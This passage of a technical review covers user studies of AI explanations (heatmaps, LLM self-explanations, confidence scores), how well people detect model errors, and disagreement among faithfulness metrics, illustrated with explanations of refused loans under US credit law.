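| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class picked when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

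Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without explanations, so it's unclear how much of the belief the explanations caused.

Grad-CAM did best in the last row, although participants who saw its heatmaps one at a time barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones. This may be because the heatmaps showed which class the model had predicted, which helps a user find the correct class only when the model is right. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time but identified the predicted class 53.6% of the time.

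The similarity scores from ProtoTree, a prototype network, also had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of how similar two image regions looked. However, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores from participants and showed prototypes separately for each class, which is not how many such networks classify images. So the results may partly reflect the simplified display.

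### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked whether people can learn a classifier's rules from heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images were shown without heatmaps; otherwise, a heatmap that merely encoded the prediction would get a perfect score.

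After $K$ training images, the benefit is

$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\Pr[\text{correct prediction after training with explanations}]}{\Pr[\text{correct prediction after training without them}]}$$

The overall utility combines the three sessions, and a value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions and did not depend on the classifier.

The experiments involved 1,150 participants and three tasks. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another distinguished two families of leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

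| Heatmaps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the dogs and the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a classifier uses the ears to tell two foxes apart, highlighting the ears doesn't show whether their width or their shape matters. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes.

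Utility scores are hard to compare between tasks because people who already predict well have less room to improve. In the last husky session, Grad-CAM heatmaps raised accuracy from 62.9% to 84.1%, a ratio of 1.34. In the second leaf session, plain gradient heatmaps raised it from 76.8% to 88.7%, a ratio of 1.15. But Grad-CAM removed 57% of the errors and plain gradients removed 51%, so the benefits were closer when measured by errors removed than by the accuracy ratios.

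Colin and colleagues also checked whether scores on a deletion test predicted which heatmaps would help users. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. This is limited evidence, since there were only six methods and only two tasks in which any of them helped. Deletion tests also have flaws, so faithfulness may still matter, but the result does show that a good deletion score can't replace testing an explanation with users.

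Written explanations can help people predict a model too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed participants GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a modified question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants predicted more accurately with GPT-4's explanations, but they first made predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people in each condition.

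### When the advice is often wrong

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with other kinds of support in three experiments. The participants, students with a background in science or engineering, earned money for each right answer.

In one experiment, explanations made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles by picking the missing picture in a grid from eight options. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81.

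The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The researchers analysed 206 trials by whether the AI was correct, and the published percentages imply that it was correct in only 108 of them (52%). The higher figure may have encouraged participants to rely on the AI too much.

Another experiment divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and each of the other four saw the AI's answer in a different form: by itself, with a written explanation, with a heatmap, or with the AI's probability for each option. Everyone attempted ten hard puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI got six right and four wrong. In a third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the AI was again wrong on 40% of the questions.

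Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that participants replaced with the right one. On the puzzles, error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Task and support | Right advice accepted (of 120) | AI errors corrected (of 80) | Right answers (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
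| Puzzles, AI's written explanation | 101 | 13 | 114 |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 91 | 30 | 121 |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 75 | 22 | 97 |
| LSAT, AI's written explanation | 107 | 38 | 145 |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 82 | 29 | 111 |
| LSAT, probabilities | 66 | 28 | 94 |

In the August 2026 revision of the paper, recovery differences across all four kinds of support narrowly miss significance (p = .055), despite the large gap between 13 and 30 corrected errors, so the revision calls the probabilities only "descriptively" best on the puzzles. The experiment had 20 people per group, with no prior calculation of how many were needed, and could easily have missed a real effect. Overall accuracy also didn't differ significantly between the four kinds of support, though all of them beat working alone.

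Even a significant result would be hard to attribute to the explanations. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The two groups also saw different selections of puzzles, because the researchers had to find four errors by each model. One group's puzzles may have been easier to correct.

To recover from an AI error, a participant must notice it and then find the right answer among the seven remaining options. Probabilities can help with the second step by showing which option the AI ranked second. The data therefore suggest, but don't establish, that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice on these puzzles.

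On the LSAT questions, people gave the most correct answers when they saw the AI's explanations, significantly more than with any other support. Their recovery rate was also highest with these explanations, although they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Claude's explanations for the puzzles justified the option it considered best, while ChatGPT-5's explanations for the LSAT briefly discussed each of the four options. Having arguments to compare may have helped LSAT readers spot errors, but the tasks, models and explanations all differed, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

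### Are probabilities a better alternative?

Participants did not fully use the information in the puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's answer, 139 of the 200 answers would have been right instead of 121. Some people use rules of this kind. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which supplied the expert explanations for the LSAT questions, 27% of the 90 participants who mentioned using confidence scores said they tended to distrust the AI when its confidence fell below a certain threshold.

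Such rules work only if answers given high probabilities tend to be right. On the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and participants who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only its choice. In the first of two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants couldn't detect when an AI was over- or underconfident, and so accepted bad advice or ignored good advice. In the second, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the AI was. Participants could then detect the miscalibration, but they distrusted the AI and used it too little.

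### What trust ratings miss

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its advice when that advice was correct, but less likely to keep their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. A trust score doesn't distinguish between these effects.

Other ratings can also mislead. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which had 210 participants, the collaboration felt most fluent in a condition where people approved almost everything, and least fluent in the two conditions with the best decisions. HIVE participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of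 5 after the task, but lowered this to 3.5 after seeing how they had done.

High trust is not always a bad sign. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the kind of support with the highest average trust rating also had the highest recovery rate in both tasks, although the differences in trust weren't significant. Under-reliance can also be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities to correct themselves, while wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Lowering such teams' trust in all AI advice could make their answers worse.

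### Persuasive but false explanations

An explanation can raise trust just by sounding convincing, so a developer who optimises for trust may end up with explanations that are plausible but false. A test of how well people predict the model is harder to pass this way because, as Colin and colleagues point out, liking an explanation doesn't improve someone's predictions.

But a prediction test exposes a false explanation only if it includes enough inputs on which the explanation leads users to predict wrongly. Suppose a model recognises pandas by the bamboo around them, but its explanations highlight the pandas' faces. A user who believes the explanations will expect the model to answer "panda" for every photograph of a panda. If 18 of 20 test photographs show pandas in bamboo and two show pandas in snow, the user predicts the model's answer correctly 90% of the time. If half show snow, the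 user's accuracy falls to 50%. In the husky experiment, Colin and colleagues made sure the classifier was wrong on half the images, so participants who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

An explanation that is merely persuasive is also less likely to pass an error-detection test, because if it makes every answer convincing, users can't tell which ones to reject. But passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would do very well without describing the model at all. A faithful explanation can also fail. If a model mistakes a black bear for a panda because of the bamboo behind it, an accurate heatmap may highlight the bamboo in that image and in a correctly labeled image of a panda, so users can't tell from the heatmap which answer is wrong.

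## When faithfulness metrics disagree: choosing the reasons for a refused loan

The law sometimes requires a faithful explanation even if it won't help people catch a model's errors. In the United States, lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for refusing them credit. Shanklin and colleagues use this case to study disagreement between faithfulness metrics. Two metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so whoever checks the reasons has to choose between the metrics.

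### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, entitles a refused applicant to the "principal reasons" for the decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

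The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose how to select the reasons. For example, the official interpretation allows a lender to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants.

In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, confirmed that the duty applies fully when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew this and other guidance in 2025, but the duty did not change.

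The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, which works only if lenders can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices are also meant to tell applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a machine learning model makes the decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It has four steps:

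1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use SHAP, with this profile as the baseline, to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the profile's score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's estimated probability of default.
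4. List the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

### Two metrics, two different reasons

Suppose a refused applicant has late payments (A), a debt in collection (B) and high card balances (C). A program can replace any of these with the reference profile's value and record the model's new estimate of the probability of default.

| Applicant's own values kept | Probability of default |
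|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| C and either A or B | 0.9 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.6 |
| Only C | 0.2 |

Late payments and a debt in collection are interchangeable in this model, because having both is no worse than having one. The next table shows how four possible notices score on the two metrics for rationales, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Stated reasons | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
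|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

If the notice gives one reason, A is better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. If it gives two, "A and C" is best on sufficiency and "A and B" is best on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Late payments alone are enough to produce most of the score, but removing them changes nothing because the debt in collection has the same effect.

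The bank's procedure, which applies SHAP to log-odds, gives a third answer. If the reference profile has a default probability of 0.1, the contributions of A, B and C are exactly equal, at 1.46 each. Applying SHAP to the probabilities instead gives 0.28 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.23 for C. The scale of the score can therefore affect which reasons an applicant receives.

Using more metrics can increase the number of attributions that score best on at least one of them. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model and three attributions of one of its predictions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution best.

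### Three choices in every metric

To locate the source of such reversals, Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness metric into three parts:

- the comparisons: which altered inputs the metric compares with the original
- the assessment: what counts as a good result in each comparison
- the aggregation: how the metric combines the results into one number

In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

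$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution from which the evaluator draws each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation.

Infidelity fits this form as follows. For each comparison, the evaluator draws a random change $I$ and computes the altered input $x'=x-I$. The assessment is

$$\ell=-\left(s(x)-s(x')-\phi^\top(x-x')\right)^2$$

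which is the squared error of the drop that the attribution $\phi$ predicts, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The aggregation is the average. The result is infidelity with its sign reversed, so it ranks all explanations in the same order as the original metric.

Changing only the comparisons can reverse a ranking. In the loan example, attribution P scores each factor by the drop from replacing it alone, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.30 for C. Attribution Q uses the SHAP contributions, which are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.23 respectively.

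| Values replaced | Actual drop | Drop predicted by P | Drop predicted by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0 | 0.57 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

If the evaluator replaces one value at a time, P has an infidelity of 0 and Q has 0.055, so P is better. If the evaluator replaces two at a time, P has 0.163 and Q has 0.037, so Q is better. The assessment and aggregation are the same in both cases.

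Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this way and conclude that faithfulness is underspecified. An explanation must make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of reasons doesn't show which claim it makes. "Late payments" could mean that late payments are enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depends on them. In the example, the first claim is largely true and the second is false. On this view, no metric is correct in general, and the evaluator has to work out which claim the explanation makes in its setting.

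The eight reconstructions are limited evidence for this view. All eight metrics compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it isn't surprising that they share a form. The framework leaves out ROAR, for instance, because ROAR retrains the model. The argument about ambiguous claims is stronger because it doesn't depend on which metrics the researchers selected.

### What the lending case settles

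Shanklin and colleagues then ask which choices in the bank's procedure the lending case can justify. They consider the explanation's form, its purposes and the rules that govern it.

All three support a reference profile close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, one of the two official examples uses people who narrowly passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a very favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input.

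The difference can change the main reason. Suppose that each percentage point of the card limit used adds 0.03 to the log-odds of default and each missing year of credit history adds 0.3. An applicant uses 80% of their card limit and has two years of history.

| Reference profile | Contribution of card balance | Contribution of short history |
|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 60% and 7 years | 0.6 | 1.5 |
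| Very favourable: 10% and 8 years | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The main reason is the short history with the first profile and the card balance with the second. There is a good argument for using the first profile, but the law doesn't require it, since the other official example compares the applicant with all applicants.

The lending case does not settle how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure divides the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the card use on file were wrong, the notice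 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. In the earlier example, late payments and the debt in collection would each get zero, although together they account for most of the score. The law requires lenders to give the principal reasons but doesn't define how to divide a joint effect among factors. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open and don't examine whether the lending case justifies the procedure's assessment and aggregation.

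### Are some metrics just unreliable?

The metrics may also disagree because some of them measure faithfulness badly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this with methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. By their approach, a metric is unreliable if it ranks the same explanation methods in very different orders on different images, just as an examination is unreliable if several examiners rank the same candidates in very different orders.

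They trained one network on CIFAR-10's small photographs and explained its predictions for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods. An edge detector, which ignores the network, served as a control. They scored the heatmaps with three metrics: AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, AOPC with the least important removed first, and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in the network's output when that pixel alone is removed. They replaced removed pixels with the average colour or with random colours.

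Their measure of agreement between images is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table shows the results for the four attribution methods, with AOPC measured after 100 removed pixels.

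| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to only 0.48. An average over thousands of images may therefore identify the best method overall but be a poor guide to the best method for a particular image. This is a problem for refusal notices because each one concerns a single applicant.

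However, low agreement doesn't prove that a metric is wrong. One explanation method may be more faithful on some images and another on others, so even an accurate metric would rank them differently from image to image. The study also covers only one model, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general conclusion about them.

Their other results are harder to explain away. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition got the best scores. The edge detector ignores the model, so no reasonable definition of faithfulness would favour its heatmaps. When they removed the most important pixels first, the top method depended on the replacement colour. Gradient × input came first with the average colour, and SHAP came first with random colours. Scores from the two kinds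 of replacement had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77, although they removed the same pixels in the same order.

Both views explain part of the disagreement. The metrics disagree in the loan example even though it involves no sampling, noise or odd-looking images, so unreliability can't be the only cause. But incomplete specification doesn't justify using a metric that gives a high score to an edge detector. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement problems exist, and argue that a reliable metric can still test the wrong claim.

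Later researchers have tested metrics against explanations of known quality. Chun Sik Chan and colleagues (2022) counted how often metrics favoured faithful explanations over random ones, and the F-Fidelity paper tested whether metrics could detect increasing amounts of noise. Such tests can expose a bad metric, but when sufficiency and comprehensiveness both detect noise well, they can't show which to use. Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) judged some metrics too unreliable for real use, and Steve Azzolin and colleagues (2025) questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some networks that process graphs.

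### Ten metrics in one objective

We wouldn't need to choose between metrics if the same explanation scored best on all of them. Guo and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to imply this for the ten removal-based metrics used to train DeepFaith, an explanation network: a certain attribution would be optimal on all ten.

But the theorem begins by supposing that this attribution exists. Their proof shows what it would have to do: whenever removing one set of features causes a larger drop than removing another, the attributions in the first set must have the larger sum. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the attributions of the three factors in the loan example:

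- Removing C causes a larger drop than removing B (0.3 against 0), so $c>b$.
- Removing A and B causes a larger drop than removing A and C (0.7 against 0.3), so $a+b>a+c$, and therefore $b>c$.

No numbers can satisfy both conditions, so the ideal attribution does not exist for this model. The same problem can arise whenever features interact.

In practice, DeepFaith searches for a good compromise. Guo and colleagues generate explanations with existing methods, discard those that score poorly on any of the ten metrics, and train the network first to imitate the rest and then to match the drops in the model's score directly. They ranked DeepFaith against 8 other methods on text and tables and 14 on images. Its average rank was between 1.8 and 4.4, depending on the task, where 1 would mean winning on every metric. This was the best result on ten of the twelve tasks and a tie for the best on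 the other two, but other methods still beat it on individual metrics.

Averaging the ranks is also a choice about what matters. Four of the ten metrics involve removing the most important features first, so the average counts success on that kind of test four times. DeepFaith turns infidelity into a correlation, so it no longer penalises attributions on the wrong scale. Combining metrics can produce a good all-round explanation, but a lender can't use it to determine whether a principal reason is one that suffices for a refusal or one that the refusal depends on.

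### What no attribution method can guarantee

Mathematical results also limit what people can learn from attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

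SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model could be any function in a large family that ordinary neural networks can represent.

Under these assumptions, a feature's attribution alone can't reliably show how the model would respond to a change in that feature near the input. Suppose income is the only feature. An applicant who earns $30,000 has a default probability of 0.7, and the baseline income of $60,000 has a probability of 0.3. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.4. In one model, the probability falls steadily as income rises from $30,000 to $60,000. In another, it first rises to 0.8 at $35,000 and then falls to 0.3. A small raise helps the applicant in the first model and hurts them in the second, but the attribution is 0.4 in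 both.

The theorem states this in terms of a user who must decide between two possible behaviours, such as "a raise helps" and "a raise hurts", from the attributions alone. Whatever rule the user follows,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case probabilities of recognising the first and second behaviour. A rule that always recognises the first behaviour at least 90% of the time can guarantee at most 10% for the second. Ignoring the attributions and guessing can achieve the same balance.

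SHAP's numbers still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but that doesn't imply that raising your income would help. The theorem also doesn't rule out useful inferences when the user knows more about the model, for example that it is linear. Gradients, which lack completeness, correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight real datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

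They recommend testing the model directly. For example, a lender can find out whether a raise would help by changing the income and running the model again. This takes many runs when many features may change together. In one of their examples, a test for whether a model responds to ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of the cases where it does, even when the model's output is guaranteed not to change sharply.

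Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models may rely on either one. They prove that no ranking of features can then have all three of these properties:

- It agrees with each model's own attributions.
- It stays the same when the model is retrained.
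- It puts every pair of features in order.

If one model relies more on income and another more on the debt ratio, any single ranking of the two must contradict one of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that when a credit report names income as the main factor, the choice of income may be arbitrary. This would matter to a regulator who wants to know what such models generally rely on. But a refusal notice concerns the model that made the decision, and the theorem allows a faithful ranking for that model. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The average is more stable, but a notice based on it could cite a factor that the lender's model hardly used.

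The two theorems are easy to confuse because "complete" means something different in each. For Caraker and colleagues, it means that the ranking orders every pair. They also incorrectly describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties.

### Advice on choosing metrics

Recent catalogues help evaluators narrow the choice of metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues sort metrics by the property they test, the type of explanation they apply to and the context they need. They also advise testing faithfulness separately from whether people understand an explanation. A lender could use the catalogue to exclude metrics that test properties other than faithfulness or are meant for heatmaps. But many faithfulness metrics would remain, and the categories don't determine which claim a refusal notice makes.

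Pereira and colleagues compared metrics on tabular data. They cite surveys that recommend choosing metrics by the type of data, the form of the explanation and its intended use. For example, they left out metrics that check where highlights fall in an image, because a table has no such layout.

Their results also show why an evaluator should avoid a metric that works like the explanation method being tested. Feature ablation explains a prediction by replacing one feature at a time and recording the change, and one of their faithfulness metrics does almost the same thing. On that metric, where 1 is perfect, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across groups of models with different levels of accuracy, while SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57 and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. The three methods scored nearly the same on a second metric, which removes features cumulatively in order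 of importance. In one typical group they scored 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50, where lower is better.

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics, trying different replacement values, and checking whether an explanation that ignores the model can get a good score. They also advise running reliability tests on the evaluator's own data and model, because results from one network may not apply to another.

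Shanklin and colleagues add that evaluators should publish and justify the choices built into a metric. For a refusal notice, a lender would have to disclose the reference profile, which factors it replaces together, and how it divides joint effects. An auditor could then repeat the calculation with a different profile and see whether the reasons given to the applicant change.
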